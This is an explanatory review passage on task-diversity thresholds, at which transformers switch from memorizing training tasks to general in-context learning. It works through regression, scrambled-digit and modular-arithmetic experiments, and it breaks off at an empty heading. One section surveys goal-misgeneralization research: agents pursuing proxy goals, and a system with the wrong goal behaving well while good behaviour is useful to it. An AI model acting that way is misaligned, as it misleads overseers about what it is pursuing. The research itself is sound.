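# Task-diversity thresholds: when neural networks stop memorizing training tasks and learn general solutions

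## What does it mean to memorize tasks or to learn a general method?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program feeds the network inputs, compares its outputs with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, often millions of times. If the training data come from many related problems, such as many lines to fit or many ways of labelling the same pictures, the network can do well either by memorizing those particular problems in its weights or by learning a general procedure that also solves problems absent from training. In several controlled experiments, the outcome depended on how many different problems the training data contained, and the change from memorizing to using a general procedure was sometimes abrupt. The task-diversity threshold is the number of problems at which this change happens.

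### Tasks and examples

In a simple model of taxi fares, each city has its own rate per kilometer, and the fare for a trip is the rate times the distance, plus or minus a little for traffic. Each city's rate is a task, meaning one problem drawn from a family. Each trip in that city, with its distance and fare, is an example of the task, and a single city can supply any number of examples. Task diversity, written M, is the number of distinct training tasks, so a network trained on ten million trips from two cities has M = 2.

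Overfitting usually means memorizing examples. The network stores individual trips and fails on new ones, so the standard check is to test it on held-out trips. A network that has memorized tasks passes this check. It has stored the rates of its two training cities, so it prices any new trip in either city correctly and makes errors only in a third city.

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, illustrated the difference between memorizing tasks and learning a general method with an example from computer vision. A network sees a picture of a rotated object and must report the angle relative to that object's standard orientation. If there are few training objects, it can memorize each one's standard orientation and work out the angle in new pictures of those objects. It can't do this for a new object unless it has learned to use reference pictures of that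 object. Their other example is a system that suggests prescriptions, with each patient a separate task. The system can memorize its training patients and ignore the medical histories it receives, which leaves it unable to use a new patient's history.

Experimenters can prevent a network from memorizing examples by never repeating one. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), every training sequence had freshly drawn data points and noise, and only the M underlying regression problems recurred. With 64 problems, a standard run contained about two million different sequences per problem, so the network could memorize only the problems themselves.

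### Learning from the input

In-context learning means solving a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They gave the model worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. The model often completed it well without having been trained on those examples.

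GPT-3 is a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Most of the experiments below also use transformers. A transformer represents each item in a sequence as a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, scores how well the item at one position matches the items at other positions and turns the scores into weights. It then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. A small network processes the result at each position, and both steps repeat over several layers. In transformers that predict the next item, a mask hides everything later in the sequence. So when the network prices the last trip in a list, the earlier trips can affect the answer only through attention.

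In-context learning is one form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, describe meta-learning as two nested loops. The inner loop adapts to one task from a handful of examples, and the outer loop improves that adaptation over many tasks. For a transformer, the outer loop is ordinary training, and the inner loop is whatever the network does with its input once its weights are fixed. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, give a criterion that can be checked without looking inside the network: a function from a set of examples and a query to an answer counts as a learning algorithm if its answers improve as the set grows.

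That criterion does not settle whether a model learns a new task from scratch using the examples in its prompt or recognizes a task it learned in training. Brown and colleagues could not tell which GPT-3 did. They suspected that tasks fall on a spectrum between the two. Unscrambling words seemed to be learned from the examples, while translation clearly had to be learned in training.

### Three ways to answer

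Suppose the training data cover two cities. A kilometer costs $1 in city A and $3 in city B. The trained network now has to predict the price of a trip.

If the receipt shows the city's name, the network can answer from memory by looking up the stored rate and multiplying it by the distance. The earlier trips on the list make no difference to the answer. This works only when the query identifies the task. A one-kilometer trip costs $1 in one city and $3 in the other, so without the name, no fixed rule from distance to fare works for both. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of two labellings, one with dogs as 0 and cats as 1, and the other with the numbers swapped. Nobody can label a photograph of a dog without first learning which labelling applies.

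*Task recognition.* If the network sees a few earlier trips from a city but not the city's name, it can compare those trips with its stored rates and pick the city that fits, even if the trips are new to it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, make the same point about Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can identify which of its training chains produced a sequence it has never seen. This takes a shorter sequence than estimating the chain's probabilities from scratch, but the network's weights have to store the probabilities of every training chain.

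In *task learning*, the network estimates the rate from the earlier trips. It doesn't need a stored list of cities, so it also works for a city C where a kilometer costs $4.

Answering from memory and task recognition both store the training tasks in the weights, so both count as memorizing solutions. Task learning is the general solution. To tell the three apart, Kirsch and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose between the first prediction in a sequence, made with no examples, and the last. A network that answers from memory is accurate on training tasks from the first prediction and does not improve. With task recognition, accuracy rises only on training tasks, while with task learning it also rises on new ones. Each task was to label images of handwritten digits. For each one, the researchers mixed the pixels in one fixed random way and reassigned the labels, so they could create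 as many tasks as they liked.

An experiment by Rajendran and colleagues shows how much it matters to stop a network from relying on memory. They used a meta-learning method whose inner loop adjusts the weights. The network had to sort photographs into five classes after seeing one example of each, so guessing would score 20%. Accuracy was 30% when every group of five classes kept the same numbering throughout training. Shuffling the numbering within the same groups raised it to 43%, and also forming the groups at random added only three more points. The shuffle did not change the photographs in each group, but it made a memorized numbering useless and also increased the number of tasks, since five classes can be numbered in 120 ways. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

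Recognition is harder to separate from learning in language models, because nobody has a list of the training tasks. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) defines recognition as identifying the task from the inputs and labels alone, without using which label goes with which input. For example, movie reviews alongside the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, which is common in training text. There is some evidence that the two abilities rely on different parts of the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports separate attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) for each. Disabling the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while disabling the learning heads mainly reduced accuracy.

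### The best predictor for a given set of tasks

Bayesian statistics provides a standard of comparison for memorizing and general solutions. A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each task it might be facing. It raises or lowers those probabilities according to how well each task explains the examples, then averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by the updated probabilities. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the memorizing and general solutions are both predictors of this kind and differ only in the prior. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the M training tasks, while the general predictor's prior is the full distribution from which the experimenter drew them.

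The taxi case shows what hangs on the difference. Say fares scatter around the exact price with a standard deviation of 50 cents, and rates across all cities follow a bell curve with mean $2 and standard deviation $1. The memorizing predictor gives each training city a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.25,

where the errors are the gaps between the actual fares and that city's prices. The general predictor starts from $2 and moves toward the rate that the trips suggest:

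estimated rate = 2 + Σ x(y − 2x) / (Σ x² + σ²),

where x is a trip's distance and y its fare.

In city B, both predictors see one trip of one kilometer for $3. City A's rate misses that fare by $2, so the memorizing predictor gives A about one three-thousandth of B's weight and estimates $2.999 per kilometer. The general predictor estimates only $2.80, so the memorizing predictor is more accurate in a city from its training set. In city C, which is new to both, the first trip is one kilometer for $4. The memorizing predictor estimates $3.00, the nearest rate in its training set, and further trips at C's rate only increase its confidence in that estimate. The general predictor estimates $3.60 after the first trip and $3.90 after a second trip of two kilometers for $8.

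In the regression literature, the memorizing predictor is the dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error) estimator and the general one is the ridge estimator. Some other papers call much the same pair "retrieval" and "inference", or "in-weights" and "in-context" learning. In the last pair, "in-context learning" means only the general solution, which is narrower than how Brown and colleagues use the term.

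*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) argues that a network with memory, trained across many tasks, ends up close to the Bayesian optimum because its training error is a sampled estimate of the quantity that the Bayesian predictor minimizes. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on ten prediction problems and four gambling problems with known optimal solutions, and found the behavior of the trained networks almost indistinguishable from the optimum. But every episode used a new task drawn from the full distribution, so there was no difference between the training tasks and the possible tasks. When M is fixed and finite, the training tasks are only some of the possible tasks, and the same argument implies that training should produce the memorizing predictor, since no other predictor can have a lower average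 error on the training tasks. Yet Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on enough regression tasks come to match the general predictor, even though their training error is then higher than the memorizing predictor's.

### From skills to goals

So far the network has only made predictions, but in reinforcement learning it chooses actions. An agent moves through an environment, such as a maze or a video game, and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into actions, to increase the total reward.

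High reward alone does not show which goal a policy has learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right required the same moves throughout training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

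From here on, a "learned goal" means what a policy competently steers toward in situations where the candidate goals call for different behavior. This follows Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022); *Goal Misgeneralization* counts a goal as consistent with a policy's behavior if the behavior amounts to doing that task well. Several goals can meet this standard in the same setting, and none of them requires a "desire" or any inner representation. The definition requires competence because some behavior gives no grounds for attributing a goal. When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view upside down, for example, it got stuck near the top of the map. The tests also limit how precisely a goal can be identified. The coin agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments before they could favor "move right".

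*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) precisely defines when an intended goal and a proxy goal differ. Its example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, which earns reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. A level, meaning one particular maze layout, is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese. Training on such levels never discourages the mouse from pursuing the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is not optimal for reaching the cheese.

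*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) works with internally represented goals rather than goals defined by behavior. Such a goal may be an explicit learned model of reward or something inside the network that plays the same role. There is a fair worry that behavior can mislead us about goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can fail for lack of skill even if it has the right goal, and that a system with the wrong goal can behave well while good behavior is useful to it. Their tests also produced a case that is hard to classify as either a goal or a distraction. In mazes containing a key that opened nothing, a language-model agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were steps toward it.

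Looking inside the network also has problems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that probes of a network's interior depend on what its internal states mean, which is disputed, and that behavioral measures depend on what researchers assume a goal to be. The behavioral definition is still useful for prediction. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, note that an agent that behaves as if it had a goal is somewhat predictable in untested situations, though they also derive bounds on what behavior alone can predict. The behavioral definition is the practical choice for small agents in mazes and games, where an experimenter can build a situation that would reveal the agent's goal and observe what it does.

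A policy trained in many environments may learn a separate goal for each one or a single goal for all of them, much as a network trained on many tasks may memorize them or learn a general method. With per-environment goals, the policy recognizes which training environment it is in and pursues the target stored for that environment. This is the counterpart of task recognition. With a shared goal, the policy pursues the same target everywhere, including in environments it has never seen. The two can earn identical reward in training. A shared goal can also differ from the intended one. The coin agent, for example, had a shared goal because it ran right in level after level, including new ones, but this was not the goal it was meant to learn.

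How many tasks must a network train on before it stops memorizing them and learns the general method, and what determines that number? Does something similar happen to an agent's goals as it trains in more environments, perhaps because one goal is simpler to store than many?

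## What happens when a transformer is trained on more and more regression tasks?

As the number of training tasks, M, grows, the network's predictions shift from the memorizing predictor's toward the general predictor's. Past a certain M, extra training data also moves them toward the general predictor's instead of away from them. Raventós and colleagues found this using a family of tasks for which both predictors have exact formulas, so they could compare a trained network's output with each directly.

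### The experiment

A task here works like a city's fare rate, except that it consists of eight numbers instead of one. Together they form the regression vector w. Each example pairs an input x, also a list of eight numbers, with an output y:

y = w·x + ε

Here w·x means multiplying each number in x by its counterpart in w and adding the results, and ε is random noise. The numbers in w and x come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. The typical size of w·x is therefore about 2.8, compared with 0.5 for the noise. One example narrows down w considerably, but it takes about eight examples to determine all eight numbers.

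Each training sequence contains 16 examples of a single task. A mask hides everything after each x, so the transformer predicts y from that x and the earlier pairs. It makes the first prediction with no worked examples and the last with 15. The training loss is the squared error averaged over the 16 predictions.

Before training, the experimenters drew M regression vectors, and each sequence used one of them, picked at random. The largest M was 2^20, about a million. The main network had the same design as GPT-2 but was tiny, with 8 layers, 2 attention heads per layer and a list of 128 numbers at each position. For every value of M, it trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in all.

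Raventós and colleagues then tested each network on new sequences from its M training tasks and on sequences from newly drawn tasks. In both cases, they measured the network's error and its distance from each benchmark predictor. This distance is the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the benchmark's on the same inputs.

### The two benchmarks

Both predictors work as in the taxi example, but with vectors in place of single rates. The dMMSE estimator averages the training vectors with weights pᵢ:

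w_dMMSE = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Sᵢ is the sum of squared errors of training vector wᵢ on the examples so far, σ² is the noise variance, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. Before the first example, all the weights are equal, so the estimate is the plain average of the training vectors.

The ridge estimator becomes

w_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of the matrix X are the inputs so far, y lists the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares. That term pulls the estimate toward zero, the center of the task distribution, and its effect fades as examples accumulate.

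A one-dimensional case shows how extra examples can make dMMSE worse. Suppose there are two training tasks, w = +1 and w = −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. A new task then supplies examples that all read x = 1, y = 0.3. The first example misses the prediction of +1 by 0.7 and that of −1 by 1.3. The unnormalized weights are exp(−0.49/0.5) ≈ 0.375 and exp(−1.69/0.5) ≈ 0.034, and dMMSE estimates

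(0.375 − 0.034) / (0.375 + 0.034) ≈ 0.83.

Ridge gives 0.3 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.24. After ten such examples, +1 outweighs −1 by about 26 billion to one, so the dMMSE estimate is 1.0 to many decimal places. Ridge gives 3 / (10 + 0.25) ≈ 0.29. The dMMSE estimate goes from 0.53 too high after one example to 0.70 too high after ten.

### Performance changes gradually

With up to about 64 (2^6) training tasks, the transformer's error closely followed that of dMMSE. The transformer was as accurate as possible on its training tasks and much less accurate than ridge on new ones.

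Above 2^6 tasks, the transformer's error began to depart from that of dMMSE and approach that of ridge, on both training tasks and new tasks. Some of this would happen even to a perfect memorizer, because dMMSE itself approaches ridge as M grows and the training vectors cover the space of possible tasks more densely. But the transformer approached ridge much faster than dMMSE did, becoming far more accurate than dMMSE on new tasks and less accurate on training tasks. With a large enough but finite number of training tasks, it came close to the best possible performance on new tasks.

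Nothing in these performance curves jumps. They bend away from dMMSE around 2^6 tasks and approach ridge over the next several doublings of M.

### Where the threshold comes from

The evidence for a threshold comes from a second experiment, in which Raventós and colleagues varied the amount of data but kept the tasks the same. At each M, they trained more networks with batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences, which gave each task two and four times as much data.

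Up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, networks trained on more data from the same tasks ended up closer to dMMSE and farther from ridge. One would expect this at every M, since a network that sees more of the same tasks should learn them better. But from 2^15 (32,768) tasks on, the effect reversed, and more data brought networks closer to ridge. If one plots distance to ridge against M, with one curve for each batch size, the curves cross between 2^14 and 2^15. Raventós and colleagues define the task-diversity threshold as this crossing point.

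The network starts to do well on new tasks before the number of training tasks reaches the threshold. At 2^14 tasks, it already does far better on new tasks than dMMSE, but more data from the same tasks makes it slightly less like ridge. Below the threshold, enlarging the dataset without adding tasks therefore hurts performance on new tasks.

The abruptness of the change is inferred from these crossing curves. If more data always pushes the network toward dMMSE below the threshold and toward ridge above it, the smooth curve must steepen as data accumulate and would become a jump with unlimited data per task. Raventós and colleagues call this an algorithmic phase transition, by analogy with water freezing at a definite temperature. No experiment can use unlimited data, and theirs increased the data fourfold for the main network and eightfold for a smaller one. The inference also assumes that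 the crossing point would stay the same if the data grew much further.

The experiment fixes the total number of sequences, so increasing M also reduces the data for each task, from two million sequences at M = 64 to about 3,900 at 2^15 and about 120 at 2^20. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates these two factors in a different family of tasks. When a set of minor tasks shared a tenth of the training data, the network stopped retrieving them from memory as their number rose. But when each task kept its share of the data, the network continued to retrieve them at every task count tested, up to 256.

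The crossing curves partly address this worry. Above the threshold, more data per task made the regression networks more like ridge, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the ridge-like behavior within the range that Raventós and colleagues tested. But even the largest batches gave each of 2^15 tasks only about 15,600 sequences. Matching the two million that each task received at M = 64 would take about 65 billion sequences in total.

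### Is the network only undertrained?

Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks above the threshold would memorize the training tasks if trained for longer. They doubled the number of training steps to a million, keeping the batch size at 256, and the curves crossed at the same M as before. They also trained networks with batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512, adjusting the number of steps to keep the total data the same. These networks behaved identically at every M, so the number of sequences per task mattered, not how training divided them into steps.

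They then used a smaller network, with 4 layers and 64 numbers per position, which needed so much less compute that they could train it for much longer. Its threshold was between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and it stayed there when they extended training from 500,000 steps to 2 million.

With fewer tasks, this small network's distance to ridge fell early in training, reached a minimum and then rose as the network moved on to dMMSE. The number of steps before the minimum grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, for up to 2^10 tasks, so quadrupling the tasks slightly less than doubled the steps. At larger M, the same rule would have put the minimum well within 2 million steps, but the distance to ridge was still falling when training ended. The curves above the threshold also looked much like that of a network that received a new task with every sequence and so had nothing to memorize.

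This break in the pattern is good evidence against the idea that the networks simply needed more training, but Raventós and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in it. Their training schedule gradually shrank the weight updates to zero by the end of the run, so a network that would have turned toward dMMSE late in training had less and less opportunity to do so.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained networks on the same kind of problem without shrinking the updates. With 362 tasks, just above the threshold in their setup, error on new tasks was lowest at step 28,300 of 150,000, and the network stayed close to ridge for the remaining four fifths of training. They still list undertraining as a possible explanation, along with a lack of capacity and the network becoming less able to change late in training,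 but they reach no firm conclusion.

Wurgaft and colleagues object to using distance to ridge as the only measure. They trained transformers on eight-dimensional regression and tracked the distance to both ridge and dMMSE, the memorizing solution. With 256 or 512 tasks, the network kept approaching ridge throughout the run, which would put it above the threshold by Raventós and colleagues' criterion. But it approached dMMSE faster. For example, with made-up numbers, if the distance to ridge falls from 10 to 8 while the distance to dMMSE falls from 10 to 5, the network has moved closer to both solutions, but more so to dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues think this refutes the claim that training above the threshold only ever favors the general solution, and they suspect that all their networks would eventually memorize.

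Their evidence shows that a falling distance to ridge is not enough to rule out that a network is moving toward dMMSE. The two benchmarks draw closer together as M grows, and a network can approach both at once. But the evidence comes from a setup with less noise, longer sequences and far fewer tasks than 2^15, so it does not show that the networks of Raventós and colleagues were moving toward dMMSE. Whether the general solution would persist through much longer training is a separate question from where it first appears.

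### Is it a blurred memory of the training tasks?

Alternatively, the network might still rely on stored tasks but have too many to store precisely. Imprecise storage might look like a general method because it would spread some probability over the gaps between the training tasks.

To examine those gaps, Raventós and colleagues blended pairs of training vectors in varying proportions. They rescaled each blend to the average length of the pair, since the midpoint of two vectors that point in different directions would otherwise be unusually short. Tasks near the midpoint are unlike either training task in the pair.

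With 2^5 tasks, the transformer's error matched dMMSE's all along the path and was much higher than ridge's in the middle. With 2^10 tasks, it did better than dMMSE in the middle but not as well as ridge. With 2^15, just above the threshold, it did as well as ridge in the middle, while dMMSE still failed there. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a similar test on regression without noise, where dMMSE picks the training task with the smallest error. On tasks between the training tasks, transformers did about as well as dMMSE when there were few training tasks and better when there were many.

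Raventós and colleagues also turned the idea of a blurred memory into a formula by replacing each of the M points in dMMSE's prior with a Gaussian cloud centered on it. This smoothed dMMSE is the same as dMMSE if the clouds are very narrow, but if they are very wide, its prior favors tasks with much larger coefficients than the real ones. The researchers chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks, which favored smoothed dMMSE because the transformer never had that information. With 2^13 or more training tasks, the transformer still did better. This rules out only one kind of imprecise memory, in which every task is blurred equally in all directions, but it is the most obvious kind.

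### Comparing the weights

Besides comparing predictions, Raventós and colleagues compared the weights of small networks trained on M tasks with those of networks trained on an unlimited supply. Averaging the weights of two networks often gives a third that works about as well if the two have learned versions of the same solution, but the average usually works badly if they have learned different ones. The loss barrier is the training loss of the averaged network minus the mean training loss of the original two. A low barrier means that the two networks lie in the same basin of the loss landscape, which is the loss plotted over all possible weights.

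For each number of training tasks M, four networks started from the same weights and saw the same inputs and noise, differing only in which tasks they received. The barrier between these networks and those trained on unlimited tasks was large below 2^13 tasks and small from about 2^13 on. The weights were also closer together at large M.

This supports the view that networks trained on many tasks find the same solution as networks with nothing to memorize. The match with the threshold is only approximate, because these small networks cross it between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, but a sizable barrier remains at 2^12.

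### Dimension, weight decay and model size

Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment with longer regression vectors. They used a larger, 12-layer network so that it could match ridge regression on the hardest version. They provided two examples per dimension and raised the noise to keep it in proportion to the signal. The threshold was roughly 2^14 tasks for 8 dimensions, 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32. That is about 2,000 tasks per dimension in each case, but three points, each known only to within a factor of two, aren't enough to establish a law.

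Linear growth would be remarkably slow, because a list of stored vectors must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to include one close to any new task. With 2^20 tasks, dMMSE accordingly fell further behind ridge as the dimension rose, while the transformer's distance to ridge on the same tasks hardly changed.

Increasing weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, lowered the threshold throughout the thousandfold range tested. But the networks above the lowered threshold matched ridge less closely. A lower threshold means that extra data begins to favor the general solution at a smaller M, but the network may still carry out that solution poorly.

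Larger networks tended to have higher thresholds. The 8-layer network's threshold was about eight times the 4-layer network's. Adding layers to the smaller network, or lengthening the list of numbers at each position, raised its threshold, but lengthening the list in the 8-layer network made no difference. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity stops affecting the threshold beyond a certain point, which the 8-layer network had already passed.

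They also drew tasks from a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and produces more extreme values. Ridge is no longer the best predictor for these tasks, so they used a network trained on unlimited tasks as the standard. The threshold again fell between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, and above it more data improved performance on new tasks. This makes it unlikely that the networks use ridge merely because it is a convenient formula. The networks seem to learn the predictor that suits the distribution of their training tasks.

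### How well the numbers carry over

Other groups have repeated the basic experiment and found the same progression at different values of M. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) uses an almost identical setup, with 8 dimensions, noise variance 0.25 and between 2 and 2^20 tasks. The networks agreed with dMMSE up to 2^6 tasks and with ridge from 2^12, and matched neither in between. The value of 2^12 is lower than the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but it marks where the finished network's error agrees with ridge, while their threshold marks where training on more data stops moving the network away from ridge.

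The networks of Carroll and colleagues switched with far fewer tasks. They behaved like dMMSE with up to 128 tasks, like ridge from 362, and somewhere in between at 182 and 256. The dimension was again 8 and the total amount of data was similar, but the network had 2 layers instead of 8, and the noise variance was half as large. Smaller versions of the network had slightly lower thresholds. A lack of storage alone is unlikely to explain the early switch, since the vectors of 362 tasks contain only 2,896 numbers and the network had 2.65 million weights. Carroll and colleagues do not rule out a capacity limit, though, because the network must also compare each stored task with the examples.

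Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reproduced the gradual curve with a much simpler model. It computes a large, fixed set of random functions of the input, and training changes only how the model combines them. It has no attention and, unlike a transformer, cannot learn new internal features. With 8 dimensions, 15 examples per sequence and noise variance 0.25, it followed dMMSE on new tasks up to M = 4 training tasks, then approached ridge until M reached about 64. It never matched ridge exactly, which Turnbull and Simon attribute partly to the small number of examples.

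So the threshold can differ from 2^14 even in eight-dimensional regression, but the transformer still moves from dMMSE toward ridge as M grows.

### Why the higher training loss is surprising

Training minimizes only the error on the training tasks, and dMMSE has the lowest possible error on them. A network that behaves like ridge therefore makes avoidable errors, such as the general predictor's estimate of $2.80 for city B's $3 rate. Above the threshold, further training doesn't remove these errors.

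The pressure to remove these errors weakens as M grows, because a longer list of training tasks gives dMMSE less of an advantage over ridge. Carroll and colleagues note that the dMMSE estimate converges to that of ridge as M goes to infinity. Both estimators also find the right vector for a training task after enough examples, so most of the difference lies in the first five or so predictions of a sequence. The two predictors still differ in practice when the network switches, however. Raventós and colleagues report that, at the threshold, dMMSE is much less accurate than ridge on new tasks, and the transformer's predictions follow ridge.

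It is also odd that the network misses the minimum training loss in a way that helps it on new tasks. Most solutions with a higher loss would be bad at new tasks as well as old ones. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why, of all the solutions that underfit the training tasks, the network learns the one that matches the distribution those tasks came from, when it has seen only M draws from that distribution.

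Raventós and colleagues call the result "non-Bayesian" because the network does not act like a Bayesian whose prior is the list of training tasks. They suggest that something in the training process implicitly favors the general solution, much as weight decay does explicitly. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the label because the general solution, ridge regression, is the Bayesian answer for a different prior, and a learner with a strong enough preference for simple solutions could reasonably choose it. Turnbull and Simon call the outcome paradoxical and propose that the general solution is a simplified version of the memorizing one, and that the network reaches this simpler version on the way to memorizing.

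## Does the same switch appear with other tasks and other networks?

Networks also switch from memorizing to a general method when the tasks involve labelling images or doing modular arithmetic, and some networks without attention switch too. The number of tasks they need ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Near the threshold, in some of these settings, one run can memorize while another that differs only in its random seed learns the general method.

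### Scrambled digits

The digit-labelling tasks of Kirsch and colleagues use images from MNIST, a standard collection. Each task scrambles the pixels with a random matrix A and reassigns the ten labels with a permutation ρ:

(image x, label y) becomes (image Ax, label ρ(y))

Multiplying by A replaces each pixel with a randomly weighted sum of all the original pixels. The result looks like noise to a person, but similar images stay fairly similar, so a learner can still tell the digits apart. The transformer receives up to 100 scrambled images from one task and predicts each image's label from the image itself and the labelled images before it.

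As the number of tasks, M, grew, the networks went from answering from memory to task recognition and then to task learning. Answering from memory is possible here because each matrix scrambles images in its own way, so a single image can identify a familiar task, whereas in regression the first x contains no information about w. The networks needed at least 2^13 (8,192) training tasks to learn new ones from the examples.

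After training on tasks made from MNIST's handwritten digits, the transformer could also learn to classify the ten kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, reaching 62% accuracy once it had seen 99 labelled examples. A transformer trained on Fashion-MNIST tasks did no better than that, and guessing would score 10%. An ordinary classifier that adjusted its weights after each of the 99 examples reached 51%. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, the transformer trained on MNIST reached only 19%.

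Kirsch and colleagues also trained a plain classifier that saw one image and no labelled examples. It failed on new tasks because each task's labels are arbitrary and can't be inferred from the image alone. The classifier therefore had to store every training task separately. Since each weight holds a roughly constant amount of information, the number of tasks it could fit grew only in proportion to its size. A large enough transformer trained on enough tasks did not have this limit, because it could work out the labelling from the examples.

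With too many tasks, the transformer's loss often stayed almost flat for a long time, around 35,000 steps in one run, before it suddenly dropped. More tasks lengthened this plateau and larger batches shortened it. Some runs were still on the plateau when training stopped at 50,000 steps, and had neither memorized the tasks nor learned a general method. Using the same labelling for part of every batch removed the plateau. The network memorized that labelling first and then learned the general method.

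### Clock arithmetic

Digit tasks are practically unlimited in number. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, used a family with only 841 members:

z = ax + by mod 29

Here "mod 29" means keeping the remainder after division by 29. The pair (a, b) is the task, and a and b can each take 29 values. If a = 2 and b = 3, the inputs x = 10 and y = 20 give 2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 80, so z = 22. The network receives up to 32 examples of x, y and z, but never a or b. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it also has to learn the arithmetic.

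He et al. kept some tasks and some pairs of inputs out of training. With few tasks and few input pairs, a six-layer network only memorized its training examples. With more input pairs, it could apply the training tasks to new pairs. With about 256 or more tasks, it also solved new tasks, at first only on input pairs it had seen in training and, with enough training pairs, on new pairs too. As it got better at new tasks, it got worse at the training tasks. The same trade-off appeared in regression.

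The figure of 256 needs some caution. The experimenters chose the training tasks in groups of four that shared values of a and b, and every batch contained all the tasks equally often, with the same inputs. They could not get the network to learn without this batch design. They also reported the best of three runs, each at its best point in training, so a network can generalize with 256 tasks but may usually need more.

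Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the experiment with 32 to 512 tasks and reported the median of four runs. With 256 and 512 training tasks, their networks also did well on new tasks if the inputs were familiar. They solved new tasks with new inputs only at the highest task counts, and the result depended on what share of the input pairs they had trained on.

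Modular arithmetic also shows what a general solution can look like inside a network. He et al. identified two methods. In the simpler one, ratio matching, the network looks for an earlier example whose inputs can be multiplied by a single number to give the new inputs. Suppose the context contains x = 1, y = 2, z = 5, and the query is x = 3, y = 6. The query is three times the example, so the answer is 3 × 5 = 15, and the network does not need to find a and b.

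The other method, modular regression, combines examples. If the context also contains x = 1, y = 3, z = 7, then a query of x = 2, y = 5 is the sum of the two examples, and the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. Two examples that are not multiples of each other are enough to answer any query this way.

Both methods need multiplication, which the network appears to handle with logarithms. Modulo 29, every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27, so adding two numbers' exponents gives the exponent of their product. For example, 3 is the 19th power and 5 is the 22nd. Their exponents add up to 41, but the powers repeat every 28 steps, so the 41st power is the same as the 13th, which is 15. The exponents can therefore be placed on a circle of 28 positions. He and colleagues found an attention head whose outputs formed such a circle, with a smaller circle of 28 positions at each point. One circle represented x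 and the other y. A later layer gave similar outputs to input pairs with the same ratio y/x, as ratio matching requires. In networks trained on fewer tasks, these patterns were ragged or missing.

Both the two-layer and the four-layer networks used ratio matching when the context held few examples. With around ten examples, the four-layer network switched to modular regression and was nearly perfect, while the two-layer network kept using ratio matching. Ratio matching needs an example with the right ratio, and because there are 30 possible ratios, ten random examples include the right one only about 29% of the time. A network can therefore be past the threshold, in that it no longer depends on stored tasks, and still solve new tasks poorly.

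### Rare classes and repeated ones

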